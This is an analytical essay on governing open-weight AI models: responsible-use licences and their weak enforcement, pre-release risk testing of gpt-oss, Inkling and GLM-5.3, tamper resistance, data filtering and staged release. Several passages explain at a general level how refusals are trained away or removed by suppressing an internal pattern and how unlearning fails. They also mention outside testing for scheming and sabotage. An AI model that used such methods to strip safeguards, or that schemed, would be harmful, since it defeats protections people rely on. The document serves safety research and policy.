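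The Free Software Foundation is right that Responsible AI Licences (RAILs) are nonfree, and OpenRAIL's designers accept this. Its complaint that RAILs don't require developers to publish training data is weaker, because the MIT and Apache licences don't require this either. BLOOM, which was released under a RAIL, is one of the most open models in the European Open Source AI Index, so a RAIL doesn't prevent a developer from publishing nearly everything. A copyleft licence would protect users from a developer that wants to lock them in, but it would do little for someone whose stalker uses a free image model against them.

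The argument about power is better. RAIL lets whoever trains a model decide alone which uses are wrong, and some of the bans are contentious. Stallman opposes clauses against military use because he isn't a pacifist, and he has supported persuading armies to adopt free software so that they can check it for back doors. His prediction that restrictions would multiply has also proved fairly accurate. Seven licences contain 22 types of clause between them, and even RAIL's supporters say the variety confuses people.

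McDuff and colleagues' translation example is weak support for Responsible AI Licences (RAILs). A hospital that would obey a licence clause would probably also heed a warning in the model card, and a careless hospital might read neither. The better reason to use a RAIL is that it could spread a norm among people who want to behave well, but only if the restrictions at least reach the people who use the model.

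### Following one restriction downstream

The licence for Stable Diffusion 2, an image model from Stability AI, forbids using the model to "defame, disparage or otherwise harass others". This covers making fake sexual images of a classmate. Suppose an artist fine-tunes the model on portraits and uploads the new version to Hugging Face. A programmer then builds that version into a free app, which a student downloads.

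The restriction often seems to carry over when someone first adapts a model. McDuff and colleagues counted 209 models with RAIL licences on Hugging Face in September 2022, 4,035 in January 2023 and 41,700 in January 2024. By then they made up 24% of the models with a stated licence, second to Apache, though they ranked fourth by downloads. Image generators were the most common type because of Stable Diffusion, and much of the growth came from derivatives of a few well-known models. Many people who altered those models thus kept the licence label, but the count doesn't show how many others dropped it.

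The number of licensed models kept growing, but their share may have fallen. In April 2025, Jewitt and colleagues found 114,797 models under licences written specifically for machine learning, or 19% of their total. Their category appears to be broader than RAIL, so the real decline could be larger than it appears.

Programmers who build an app with a model usually drop the restrictions in the model's licence. Jewitt and colleagues searched GitHub for Python files that mentioned any of 9,112 popular models. They analysed the structure of each file to confirm that the program ran the model and didn't just name it in a comment, then used software to scan the licence and notice files of the 136,375 projects that remained. Only 0.4% of projects using a model with a machine-learning licence kept a licence of that type, compared with 25.3% for copyleft licences.

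They also found that the project's licence conflicted with the model's in 35.5% of 362,424 links between the two. In 84.9% of these conflicts, a model with a machine-learning licence was part of a project with a permissive one. Choosing a compatible licence would have fixed 86.4% of all the conflicts, so carelessness is a more likely explanation than defiance.

The 35.5% is not a reliable count of licence violations. Many of these projects probably contain no weights and download the model from Hugging Face when someone runs the program. In that case, the programmer can put their own code under MIT while the model keeps its own licence. The researchers assumed that a machine-learning licence requires an application to include the model's terms anyway, which a lawyer might dispute. A European Union compatibility table that does not cover such terms flagged only 3.2% of the links. The data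 also depends on people labelling their models correctly.

The 0.4% figure is more useful here because hardly any programmers repeated the restriction, whether or not they had a legal duty to do so. The student who opens the app is therefore unlikely to see the ban on harassment and has never agreed to it.

### Whether a court would enforce a use restriction

Stability AI would struggle to take the student to court. Henderson and Lemley (2024), in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*, argue that US copyright law probably does not protect weights. Copyright covers creative expression, while weights are closer to a procedure for turning inputs into outputs. If nobody owns a copyright in the weights, people need no permission to copy them, and a licence's conditions on that permission lose their force.

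The same reasoning undermines every licence for weights, including the copyleft licences that the Free Software Foundation recommends. It matters least for the MIT licence, which imposes so few conditions that developers who release weights under it have almost nothing to lose.

A developer could still argue that downloading the model created a contract, but that contract would bind only the people who made it, and the student made none with Stability AI. The artist may have agreed to the terms when downloading the original model, but did not make the images. Some US courts will not enforce a contract that forbids copying something that copyright does not protect, even against someone who agreed to it. Henderson and Lemley also think US laws against hacking and breaking copy protection would be of little help.

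By late 2024, no model developer had asked a court for damages or an injunction over its terms of use, although some had suspended accounts. Developers of closed models can cut off customers this way, but the developer of a downloaded model has no account to suspend. Henderson and Lemley consider Stable Diffusion a perfect test case for enforcing such terms, since large numbers of people had used it to make sexual images without the subjects' consent, yet no developer sued those users. The San Francisco City Attorney sued websites that offered such images in August 2024 under California's business law.

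Some lawyers also question how RAIL is written. Kate Downing questioned whether vague ethical rules have any legal effect. Mitchell (2023), in *Where is the rule that makes vague license rules legal no-ops?*, knew of no principle that would void them automatically. But Mitchell had earlier found gaps in Open RAIL-M's enforcement provisions and wondered whether the licence was meant mainly to express concern. The Turing Way's *Licensing Machine Learning models*, a guide for researchers, describes enforcement as still under development and suggests learning from free-software organisations, including the Free Software Foundation.

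Henderson and Lemley see some benefit in these terms being weak, because a company that could enforce them might use them against competitors or against researchers who test its model for faults. Henderson and Lemley would prefer legislators to decide which uses of AI to ban.

Companies cite their licence terms when governments ask about risk. In 2024 a US agency asked whether open models could harm equity in areas such as health care and criminal justice, and Meta pointed to the uses that Llama 2's policy prohibits. Such a policy may influence a company whose lawyers read licences before it adopts a model, but there is little evidence of how often this happens. *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence to AI Model Behavioral Use* (2025) still called for research into whether Responsible AI Licenses (RAIL) work.

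### Licences of the leading models in 2026

The GLM-5.3 licence addresses a safety concern without listing forbidden uses, by requiring a security review for the largest sellers of access to models. noze explains that the review applies to businesses that let customers run or fine-tune the model with meaningful control over its inputs, settings or training data. Companies are exempt if they only build GLM-5.3 into a feature of their own product, or if they pass requests to a model hosted by someone else. Z.ai decides what the review covers and how to carry it out, but must do so reasonably. Brand and Lambert add that the English text never defines "affiliates", while the Chinese text uses a term that Chinese law defines.

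Security was a reasonable concern, because Z.ai's model card reports that the model's hacking ability grew faster during training than the company expected. A large cloud company could give a vast number of customers access to that ability and could also watch for abuse, so a review might do some good. The review would also be easier to enforce than a ban on harassment, because a large company has a reputation to protect and will want access to Z.ai's next model.

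However, the clause doesn't cover most of the people who might misuse the model. A criminal can download the weights or rent them from a smaller host without any review. Even large companies may be able to avoid the clause. Microsoft's AI model catalogue entry, *FW GLM 5.3*, offers the model through a smaller company, Fireworks AI, and labels the service a non-Microsoft product. If Fireworks hosts the model and Microsoft only relays requests, the exemption may apply.

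Leading open-weight models had the following licences in August and September 2026:

| Model | Licence | Main condition |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4-Pro, V4-Flash | MIT | Keep the notice |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | MIT | Keep the notice |
| GLM-5.3 | Z.ai's own | Security review for model-service companies above $10 billion a year |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot's own | Separate agreement for model-service companies above $20 million a year |
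| Qwen3.8-Max | Alibaba's own | Separate agreement above a revenue threshold |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Apache 2.0 | Keep the notice |
| MiniMax M3 | MiniMax's own | Separate agreement above $20 million a year; some banned uses |

Google and Meta have moved in the opposite direction from Moonshot and Z.ai, and now use Apache 2.0 for their open models, according to Brand and Lambert. Willison had warned in April 2025 that Llama's licence was becoming a liability because developers could get a good model elsewhere with fewer conditions. Since the switch, Meta's licence no longer requires users to follow an acceptable use policy.

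Developers seem to add licence conditions when their models are good enough for customers to accept the terms. K3's licence, at least, hasn't kept people away. Forkast reports 2.78 million downloads for K3 in September, compared with 4.65 million for DeepSeek V4-Flash and 441,000 for GLM-5.3-Flash, and blames the licence for holding K3 back. But few people can store K3's 1.56 terabytes of files, let alone run the model, and it still had about six times as many downloads as GLM-5.3-Flash, which has an MIT licence.

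A company can seek revenue without restricting its weights. DeepSeek kept the MIT licence for V4-Pro and raised the peak price of its own service by 350%, according to Huxiu. Alibaba restricts its largest model but leaves smaller ones under Apache 2.0 to attract developers. MiniMax M3 is the only model in the table whose licence lists banned uses, but that licence is less restrictive than the one for MiniMax's earlier M2.7, which prohibited all commercial use.

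## Testing and protecting a model before its weights are published

Licences do little to stop someone who means harm, and nobody can recall a published model. Before release, a developer therefore has to find out what harm people could do with the model and build in any protection that it wants to last.

### From a named threat to a decision

The most thorough assessments of open models go through roughly the same steps:

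1. Name the threat: who might misuse the model, and for what.
2. Set the baseline: what that person could already do with other models, search engines and books.
3. Measure the model as released, with its refusals in place.
4. Measure it again in worst-case testing, after training the refusals away.
5. Compare the results with the baseline.
6. Decide whether to publish the weights, limit access to them or hold them back.

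Developers often don't specify which attackers they are concerned about. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, proposes describing an attacker by six attributes: technical skill, knowledge of the subject, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. A chemistry graduate with a laptop and a free month needs very different help from a model than a state laboratory does, so a test designed around one reveals little about the risk from the other. Zhang wants developers to write the profile before testing, much as medical researchers register their analysis plan before a trial.

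Developers test a model for dangerous capabilities with sets of questions that a computer can mark. They also ask specialists to try to get harmful help from the model, or run uplift trials, in which some volunteers attempt a task with the model and others attempt it without. Question sets are cheap to run, but a high score does not prove that a novice could do the work in a laboratory with the model's help.

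Many developers stop after testing the version they intend to publish. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) notes that 2024 reports on Google's Gemma and Meta's Llama 3 estimated possible harm from how often the models refused unsafe requests. A refusal rate describes the model as published, but an attacker can train the refusals away. In worst-case testing, the developer removes the refusals itself, sometimes also trains the model in the dangerous subject, and repeats the tests. The result is still an estimate, because a more skilled attacker may get more harmful output from the model. David Krueger, a professor of machine learning, told Canada's House of Commons in February 2026 that current tests can show that a system is dangerous but not that it is safe (quoted in Zhang).

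### Marginal risk

Marginal risk is the risk that a release adds to what existing models and other tools already make possible. If a worst-case test finds that a model can explain how to grow a dangerous bacterium, but a university textbook explains it too, publishing the model changes little. According to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), a high-level consensus had emerged by January 2025 that assessing marginal risk was the right way to evaluate openness.

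*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani et al., 2024) divides the analysis into six steps. The table applies them to an imaginary open model that can copy anyone's voice from a short recording.

| Step | Question | Voice-copying example |
|---|---|---|
| Threat | Who would misuse the model, and how? | A fraudster phones a pensioner in her grandson's voice and asks for money |
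| Existing risk | How serious is the harm without open models? | Fraudsters already pose as relatives, and some use closed voice-copying services |
| Existing defences | What already limits the harm? | Banks delay unusual transfers, and families ring back to check |
| Evidence of marginal risk | What does the open model add? | Perhaps cheaper or more convincing calls, which someone would have to test |
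| Ease of defence | How easily can society deal with the addition? | Banks could stop accepting a voice as proof of identity |
| Uncertainty and assumptions | What could overturn the answer? | Fraudsters may adopt the model faster than banks adapt |

Kapoor and colleagues found that earlier studies of misuse had covered different parts of the risk analysis under different assumptions, and that the research at the time was not enough to establish the marginal risk of open models. Two people can therefore disagree about a model's risk even when their findings are compatible, for example if one has shown that the model gives accurate advice and the other that the advice is already on the internet.

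The method works only if developers can agree on a baseline. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) notes that companies' reports sometimes present the same biology test differently. The Virology Capabilities Test, for example, appears in several variants, so one company's score is a poor baseline for another company's model. Tse and colleagues say that most evaluations still fail to compare models systematically with the alternatives.

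### OpenAI's tests of gpt-oss

Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI tried to make gpt-oss-120b as dangerous as they could in biology and cybersecurity before the company published it in August 2025. They imagined an attacker with technical expertise, strong training infrastructure and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, but without the means to build a comparable model from scratch. OpenAI also tracks whether models can improve themselves, but the team left that out because the model was not close to a worrying level and a little more training was unlikely to change this.

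OpenAI rates a model's biological capability as "High" if the model could give a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. The imaginary attacker is an expert, but still matters to this threshold because an expert could alter the model and publish the result for novices to download.

For baselines, the team used three open-weight models (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking) and OpenAI's closed model o3, which OpenAI had already rated below High. Some tests also had scores from human experts. The team then made a version of gpt-oss that hardly ever refused, and trained further versions in biology, with a web browser, and in hacking exercises. The biology version performed as follows:

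| Test | What it measures | Result for gpt-oss after biology training |
|---|---|---|
| Gryphon Free Response | Long written answers about the stages of creating a biological threat | Above the experts, below o3, level with the open models |
| Tacit Knowledge | Practical know-how that people seldom write down | One point above o3, level with Kimi K2 |
| ProtocolQA | Finding errors in laboratory instructions | Below the experts and o3, slightly above DeepSeek R1 |
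| TroubleshootingBench | Working out why an experiment failed, using unpublished instructions | Below the experts and o3, clearly above the open models |

Testing only the released version would have misled OpenAI, because that version refused every question on the Gryphon test and so scored zero. SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, ran four more tests. On these, the altered model averaged about the same as o3 and three to five points more than DeepSeek R1 with a browser.

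Hacking practice had much less effect. The team trained the model on 264 "capture the flag" challenges, in which contestants break into a system to find a hidden piece of text. Its score on professional-level challenges rose by less than the margin of error. In simulated computer networks, no model, including o3, achieved anything without hints. Most failures came from general weaknesses, such as managing time badly or abandoning a good approach too soon. These results were soon out of date, as Anthropic reported in April 2026 that its closed model Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of previously unknown vulnerabilities in major operating systems and browsers.

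OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that gpt-oss did not reach High in either field, even after the extra training. Wallace and colleagues thought the release might slightly increase the biological capability that open models already offered. Their findings contributed to OpenAI's decision to publish.

The conclusion about marginal risk is fairly strong, because the team didn't train the rival open models for harm and the comparison therefore probably exaggerated gpt-oss's lead. The estimate of absolute risk is less secure, because the team had little training data, gave the model simple tools and did not restore the hazardous text that OpenAI had filtered out of the original training data. o3 is also an awkward baseline for an open model, because OpenAI can close the account of someone who tricks o3 into helping.

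OpenAI also asked outsiders to review its method, including METR (2025), a non-profit that evaluates AI models. METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement and needed OpenAI's approval to publish its account. OpenAI considered only recommendations it could carry out within 14 business days, and did not ask METR whether to release the weights. OpenAI counted nine of METR's 17 recommendations as adopted, including a check on ProtocolQA that revealed inflated scores, which OpenAI then corrected.

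OpenAI did not say what would count as High. METR asked for clear criteria, and asked again after seeing the published study. OpenAI replied that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry but did not share them or the reasons for them. Outsiders can therefore examine the scores but cannot check how OpenAI used them to reach its verdict. The review also excluded attackers with more resources than OpenAI had assumed. For example, if a biology start-up extensively retrained the model for honest purposes and published the new weights, the study would not cover the danger of that derivative.

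### Thinking Machines' assessment of Inkling

The American company Thinking Machines published two open-weight models, Inkling and Inkling-Small, in July 2026. Its *A Safe Path to Open Weights* describes the assessment behind the decision. Neither model was among the most capable available, so the company mainly asked whether publishing them would add material risk beyond what existing open-weight models already posed. It also considered whether the models' handling of images and sound, or the ease of adapting them, would make dangerous abilities easier to use.

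The company's own tests had three parts. It tested what the models knew about weapons and hacking, and whether they could apply that knowledge in realistic settings. It tried a broad range of harmful requests, including some in which the models used software tools. It also paired harmful prompts with similar harmless ones in 17 languages, using text, images and audio. Such pairs can show whether a model refuses too much or too little.

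Four outside organisations had early access to Inkling:

- Scale AI looked for general misuse.
- Handshake AI tested conversations with vulnerable users, including on suicide, eating disorders and child safety.
- FAR.AI tried to draw out dangerous abilities in cybersecurity and in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.
- Apollo Research looked for scheming, sabotage and signs that the model knew it was under test.

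For its worst-case test, Thinking Machines trained variants of both models to comply with harmful requests and reran the weapons and hacking tests. The variants gave no new help and remained comparable to existing open models. The outside testers found no abilities that would meaningfully increase real-world risk beyond what open models allowed. Where they examined safeguards, they did not find them meaningfully weaker. The company concluded that the release was unlikely to add material risk.

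Thinking Machines' assessment covered more kinds of harm than OpenAI's, and more outsiders tested the model directly. Its worst-case test seems milder, because OpenAI also trained its models to be better at biology and hacking, while Thinking Machines describes only removing refusals. Thinking Machines' account contains no scores and does not name the open models it used for comparison, so readers have to trust its summary of the results, including what the outside testers found.

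The decision also relied heavily on marginal risk. Thinking Machines argued that people could already download models at least as capable in the dangerous fields, and that defenders already had to cope with them. It accepts that this reasoning will have to change as its models approach the frontier. It has promised but not yet published a fuller framework that covers what evidence should allow or stop a release.

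### The Concordia AI and Z.ai framework

The framework that Tse and colleagues published in November 2026 attempts to set such rules for the most capable open-weight models. They ask developers to consider four dimensions together:

- deployment environment: where people will run the model, for what purpose and under what oversight;
- threat source: who or what could cause harm, such as criminals, careless operators or faults in the model itself;
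- enabling capability: what the model can do that would make a particular harm possible;
- societal resilience: how well society can withstand the harm and recover from it.

The danger a release creates depends on environment, threat source and capability. The release crosses the threshold when that danger is more than society can absorb. A model that is good at hacking might therefore be unacceptable to release now but acceptable once banks and hospitals improve their security. Open models can help with this, because defenders can adapt them and run them on their own machines. But people in every country can download the weights on the same day, so a developer presumably has to plan for the least prepared places.

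Tse and colleagues set lower thresholds for open-weight models because the developer loses the filters and account bans that reduce some of the danger of a closed model. Publishing the weights also gives everyone access at once, from ordinary users with off-the-shelf tools to groups with as much money and expertise as the developer, and ordinary users can run copies that the better-resourced groups have altered.

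A developer can judge a closed model by how the whole system behaves with its protections on, but it should therefore judge an open model by the most a well-resourced attacker could get out of it. An ability that is tolerable in a closed model may be too dangerous in an open one.

The assessment puts a model in one of three zones:

| Zone | Condition | What the developer should do |
|---|---|---|
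| Green | The risk is broadly acceptable, even from copies that others have altered for harm | Publish the weights with documentation, and monitor their effects |
| Yellow | The risk is tolerable only if the developer and hosting platforms take further measures | Restrict access, or widen it in steps |
| Red | The model crosses a red line, meaning an unacceptable outcome in a field such as biological threats or hacking | Suspend the release and reassess |

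The yellow zone is the difficult one because the usual remedies depend on controlling access. Once the weights are public, the only remaining protection is the model's own training. Tse and colleagues want developers to report wider uncertainty because they can't be sure how long that protection will last.

How much testing a model needs depends on how it compares with the best closed models. A model that exceeds them needs the most intensive evaluation and a third-party audit. One that matches them needs standard tests, and one well below them needs only simplified tests. Developers should also retest a model when they change its training data, its training method or the tools it can use.

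The framework contains few numbers. Tse and colleagues want developers to set thresholds by a "holistic judgment", the same approach that left METR unable to check OpenAI's verdict, and they expect different developers to reach different conclusions about the same model. A developer that wants to publish, as Z.ai does, has a reason to choose the greener zone. The framework gives critics some specific questions to ask, such as whether a developer tested its model without refusals, but they will find it hard to prove that a developer has put a model in the wrong zone.

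### When small steps add up

Marginal risk is a sensible measure for one release, but it can mislead when developers apply it to a series of releases. In a hypothetical example, experts score models from 0 to 100 on how much they help a novice with a dangerous task. The best open model scores 50, and everyone agrees that 60 would be unacceptable. Five developers then publish models in turn.

| Developer | Score | Points added over the last release | Points added since the start |
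|---|---|---|---|
| A | 52 | 2 | 2 |
| B | 54 | 2 | 4 |
| C | 56 | 2 | 6 |
| D | 58 | 2 | 8 |
| E | 60 | 2 | 10 |

Each developer can honestly report a small marginal risk while the increases add up to the unacceptable score. Developers may not detect these increases, because some scores in OpenAI's study had margins of error several points wide, and a two-point rise could look like noise.

The measure also helps developers who publish after a reckless one. If C breaks a norm by publishing without any tests, its model still raises the baseline for D and E. Their own releases then look safer and are easier to excuse.

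Each release becomes the baseline for the next, so comparing a model only with the last one released leaves out part of its effect. Once C's model is public, D prevents little harm by withholding a slightly better one, and users lose its benefits. This is a reasonable argument for D's release considered on its own, but the release also makes it easier for E to justify releasing the next model.

Wallace and colleagues anticipated the problem and advised developers to consider absolute risk as well, so that a series of small advances does not bring open models to a high level of risk. Tse and colleagues similarly recommend that developers periodically review whether the trend across releases has changed the appropriate threshold. Their red lines also help because they depend on what a model makes possible, not on what rivals have published.

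In the example, a red line at 60 would stop E but not D, whose model scores 58 and might gain the missing two points from an attacker's fine-tuning. A lower line for open weights accounts for this possibility. A review after C's release would also reveal a rise of six points, if someone was still comparing models with the original 50. Tse and colleagues do not say how often to hold a review or how large a rise should prompt action, and they leave the review to each developer, though no single developer caused the rise. Developers could make the trend easier to see by reporting every result against both the latest release and a fixed baseline, such as the best open model on an agreed date.

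### Protections that survive release

Many researchers favour filtering hazardous material out of the training data, because an attacker then has to teach the model that material instead of uncovering hidden knowledge. Filtering also fits Stallman's view that developers may choose a program's features but not how people use it.

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained language models with 6.9 billion parameters on data from which they had filtered text related to biological threats. They then trained the models on such text, as an attacker might. The models resisted up to 10,000 training steps (small adjustments to the weights) and 300 million tokens (word fragments), more than ten times as much as models with safeguards added after training. The filtering did not noticeably harm unrelated abilities. It took less than 1% of the computing power needed to train the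 model, although it also removed many harmless documents, according to Casper and colleagues.

A filtered model can still use dangerous information that someone gives it. The researchers' models could answer questions about biological threats when given a text containing the answer. An attacker could therefore connect a model to a search engine or give it scientific papers. Human novices search less effectively than experts, and a filtered model may have the same weakness, but Casper and colleagues knew of no test of this in large models.

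It is also unclear how well filtering works on much larger models. GLM-5.3 has more than a hundred times as many parameters as the models in *Deep Ignorance*, and larger models may learn a subject from the few documents that a filter misses. OpenAI filtered hazardous biological text out of gpt-oss's training data and roughly halved the amount of some other biology data. Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a closed OpenAI model of similar general ability whose biology data had not been halved, and found that gpt-oss did about as well on biology as one would expect without these changes. This suggests that others should not regard a model as safe just because its developer says it filtered the data. It doesn't contradict *Deep Ignorance*, because half of a large collection may be plenty to learn from.

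How well filtering training data works also depends on the subject. Thinking Machines argues that much dangerous biology consists of specific experimental findings, which a model learns from particular documents and might not infer without them. Hacking is harder to separate out because it draws on the same knowledge as ordinary programming and computer security. Filtering is therefore least promising for hacking, the ability that worried Z.ai in GLM-5.3. Casper and colleagues report that filtering also works poorly against general tendencies such as toxic language, because a model needs little further training to acquire them.

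Tamper-resistant training is meant to make dangerous knowledge hard to recover from a model that may already have it. In one version, the developer simulates attacks during training and adjusts the weights so that the attacks make less progress. Researchers who propose these methods often report that they withstand thousands of examples. When other researchers attack the same models, the best defences last only several hundred steps, and the more durable ones tend to damage the model's general knowledge and fluency. Methods that are supposed to make a model "unlearn" a subject often only hide the knowledge.

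Even 10,000 steps may be a modest obstacle, since Casper and colleagues note that an attack of thousands of steps may take minutes and cost tens of dollars. Collecting suitable training text could be harder than paying for the computing, but nobody has established how much harder. Casper (2025) estimated in *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models* that choosing training data carefully makes models about ten times more resistant to tampering. That might deter someone who is merely curious, but a well-funded group could do ten times the work.

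Modular training is a newer method in which the developer arranges the original training so that a chosen ability develops in a separate part of the model, then publishes the model without that part. Approved users, such as a biosecurity laboratory, could receive the complete version. But Tse and colleagues caution that researchers had demonstrated the method only at small scale by 2026, and that a user could still supply the missing information from outside.

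### What developers do in practice

Few developers test open models as these researchers recommend. In *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches*, a review for the research organisation RAND, Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) set four criteria for evaluations suited to the particular risks of open weights and applied them to 37 model families released between January 2025 and April 2026. Only one family met all four, and most met none.

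In an earlier survey, Casper and colleagues read the documentation for the most popular 2025 model family from each of the ten organisations with the most downloads on Hugging Face in October 2025. Six organisations mentioned choosing training data for safety, two of them in no more than three sentences. Only OpenAI reported testing its model after tampering. None mentioned training a model to resist tampering, releasing it in stages or tracing its copies. Among developers of image and video models that people commonly used for deepfakes, only those behind FLUX and Wan mentioned any of these measures, and both mentioned only the choice of data. Some developers may have done more than they reported, but unreported tests do little to establish a norm.

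There are some signs that the norm is spreading among people who write about release, and that at least one company has copied another's practice. OpenAI hoped its study would guide other developers, and Thinking Machines, which credits OpenAI's work on fine-tuning safety, ran a similar test a year later. Inkling came out too late for RAND's review. The documentation for Z.ai's GLM-4.5 was among those that mentioned none of the measures in 2025, but Z.ai has now helped write a framework that calls worst-case testing a necessary step. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes that developers decide how open to make a model based on how safe it has been shown to be and the risks of its context.

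Developers have limited reasons to go further. A worst-case test costs money and its result may delay a release, while a rival that skips the test can publish sooner. Casper and colleagues report that some major developers also use legal terms or technical obstacles to discourage outsiders from testing their safeguards. Small laboratories could not easily afford to imitate an attacker with a million dollars, though Tse and colleagues would ask less of them if their models are well below the frontier. Independent researchers can run their own worst-case tests once the weights are public, but by then anyone can download the model.

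## Releasing in stages

In a staged release, a developer widens access to a model step by step, so that outsiders can examine it while the developer can still change its plans. OpenAI tried this with GPT-2 in 2019, and Z.ai did something that looked similar with GLM-5.3 in 2026.

### The steps and what a developer can undo

Zhang describes access as a spectrum that runs from closed services through gated releases to unrestricted downloads. A developer that used the whole spectrum might release a model in five steps. One step is to offer an API, which lets customers' programs send requests to the model on the developer's servers.

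| Step | Who gets what | What the developer can learn | What it can still undo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selected testers | Invited specialists use the model, usually on the developer's servers | Whether the model has the dangerous abilities they look for | Nearly everything |
| Monitored API | The public sends requests to the developer's servers | How people use and misuse the model | It can block accounts, add filters or withdraw the model, but people keep the output |
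| Hosted fine-tuning | Customers train their own versions, which stay on the developer's servers | How easily people can adapt the model, including for harm | It can delete a version or close an account |
| Gated download | Approved applicants receive the weights | What researchers find inside the model | It can refuse new applicants but cannot retrieve copies |
| Public weights | Anyone downloads the weights | What a much larger number of people find and build | It can publish a better version but cannot withdraw the old one |

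Developers lose most of their control over a model when they offer the weights as a gated download, even though the weights are not yet officially public. They can no longer switch the model off, and they depend on every recipient to keep the files private.

Seeing little misuse on a monitored API is only weak evidence that a model's weights are safe to publish. A criminal who knows that the weights are coming in two weeks has good reason to wait for a copy that nobody monitors. The developer's filters also run during the API stage, and they don't come with the download. Seeing a lot of misuse is more informative, because if people misuse a model even while the developer is monitoring it, they will probably misuse it more after the weights are released.

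### Thinking Machines' proposal

In the post explaining Inkling's release, Thinking Machines also proposed releasing stronger models in stages. People who defend computer systems would use the model first, on the developer's servers, so they could find and fix weaknesses before attackers had the same tool. The company compared this to the way security researchers privately warn a software maker before they publish a flaw.

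Vetted defenders would also get hosted fine-tuning, because some defensive tools need extra training. For example, the team that won the AI Cyber Challenge, run by the US defence research agency DARPA, had fine-tuned a model to find and fix software flaws. Vetted safety researchers could directly examine and alter the model's internals. Researchers with such access to earlier models discovered how shallow refusals are, and one team could remove them by suppressing a single pattern in a model's internal activity. The general public would get monitored access before the weights were released.

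At each stage, the developer would choose the most open option that the evidence supports. It wouldn't have to eventually make the weights public, and it could release a model it had held back if society's defences improved.

Thinking Machines has a commercial interest in one of these steps, hosted fine-tuning, which it sells through a service called Tinker. Its case for the step is still reasonable, because customers can train a model on their own data and with their own methods while the host monitors usage and can revoke access. The company accepts that customers could do more harm this way than through an ordinary API. Supporters of free software would object that a hosted model gives its users none of the four freedoms, because they can run it only for as long as the host allows.

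The proposal leaves open what evidence should justify moving to the next stage, how uncertainty should affect the decision, which changes should pause progress, and how to measure whether society is ready. Until someone answers these questions, a developer can move at whatever speed suits it and still claim to follow the evidence. Moving slowly is not always safer. Thinking Machines points out that models improve so fast that lessons from a long stage may be out of date by the time it ends. Its account of the Inkling release describes early access for outside testers but no period of monitored public access, so the release does not seem to have tested the full sequence.

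### GPT-2 and the replicators

OpenAI announced GPT-2 on 14 February 2019 and published only the smallest of its four versions. It feared that people would use the largest to write misleading news, impersonate others online, and automate abuse and spam. It published the other three over the next nine months.

| Date in 2019 | Parameters | What OpenAI published with the weights |
|---|---|---|
| 14 February | 124 million | A paper and samples of the full model's writing |
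| May | 355 million | A large collection of GPT-2's output, for research on detecting it |
| 20 August | 774 million | A six-month report and a template contract for sharing models with researchers |
| 5 November | 1.5 billion | A final report and a program for detecting GPT-2's text |

OpenAI and its partners used the time for research. Researchers at Cornell University asked people to rate the credibility of generated news stories out of 10. The average was 6.07 for the 355-million-parameter version, 6.72 for the 774-million-parameter version and 6.91 for the full model, so the last increase in size seemed to add little credibility. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute found that they could fine-tune GPT-2 to write extremist propaganda. OpenAI's detector recognised about 95% of the full model's text, which the company thought was too low to rely on the detector alone. OpenAI had found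 no strong evidence of misuse, but acknowledged that it could not know about every threat.

These findings were mixed, and OpenAI had never said what result would stop the release. In May it had listed some factors in its decisions, including how easily people could use each model size, how soon others might publish an equivalent, signs of misuse, and demand for beneficial uses, but it did not set a threshold for any of them.

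By August, OpenAI had spoken to more than five groups that had already replicated GPT-2. On 22 August, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen of Brown University published their own version with 1.5 billion parameters. They estimated that the computing cost about $50,000 and argued that many others could do the same. By the time OpenAI released its own full model about ten weeks later, withholding it prevented very little.

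The delay probably didn't prevent much harm, since the full model doesn't seem to have caused much after its release. GPT-2 was probably too weak to do what OpenAI feared. The delay did lead to research on detection and misuse, and it somewhat influenced other developers. According to OpenAI, Hugging Face and a team from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) and the University of Washington took a similar approach to their own releases.

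Connor Leahy, then a student in Munich, was one of the people who tried to replicate GPT-2. In June 2019 he announced that he would publish his version, but he changed his mind after talking to OpenAI and others. He wrote that somebody would eventually build a truly dangerous model, and that researchers needed to have accepted safety norms before then. He gave up little by withholding his copy, because it turned out to be considerably weaker than the original. Still, his decision is a rare example of someone outside a laboratory following a release norm that nobody could enforce.

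A year later Leahy helped found EleutherAI, which set out to build an open equivalent of GPT-3, a model OpenAI offered only through an API. EleutherAI published GPT-Neo in March 2021 and the larger GPT-J that June. Leahy explained at the time that OpenAI had already described how GPT-3 worked, so any organisation with enough money could build a similar model. In his view, withholding open copies would do little to stop well-funded groups and would mainly hold back academics and independent safety researchers, who needed the weights to study what happened inside such models.

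That argument leaves out people who would misuse a model but could never afford to train one. They gain from an open replica, as poor researchers do. But EleutherAI had a good reason to treat GPT-3 differently from GPT-2. OpenAI was releasing GPT-2 in stages, so anyone who held back a replica could expect the original within months. OpenAI had announced no later stage for GPT-3, and it never published the weights.

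### LLaMA and WizardLM-2

Meta used a gated download for LLaMA, a family of four language models announced on 24 February 2023. It considered each application separately and gave the weights to researchers who agreed to use them for non-commercial research. On 3 March, someone posted a link to the files on 4chan, an anonymous message board. Meta asked websites to remove some of the copies and continued to approve applicants. It said its approach balanced responsibility and openness, although some people had tried to get around the approval process.

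By the middle of March, programmers were running the smallest version of LLaMA on laptops, and Stanford researchers had fine-tuned it into a chatbot called Alpaca. That July, Meta released Llama 2 to nearly anyone who accepted its licence.

The leak did not take much bad luck, because the chance of a leak rises quickly with the number of recipients. If each of *n* recipients independently has the same small chance *p* of passing the files on, the chance of at least one leak is 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. If *p* is 0.5%, that chance is about 10% with 20 recipients and over 99% with 1,000. A developer can reasonably share weights with a few laboratories it knows well. Giving access to large numbers of researchers is close to a public release, so the developer should do its worst-case testing first.

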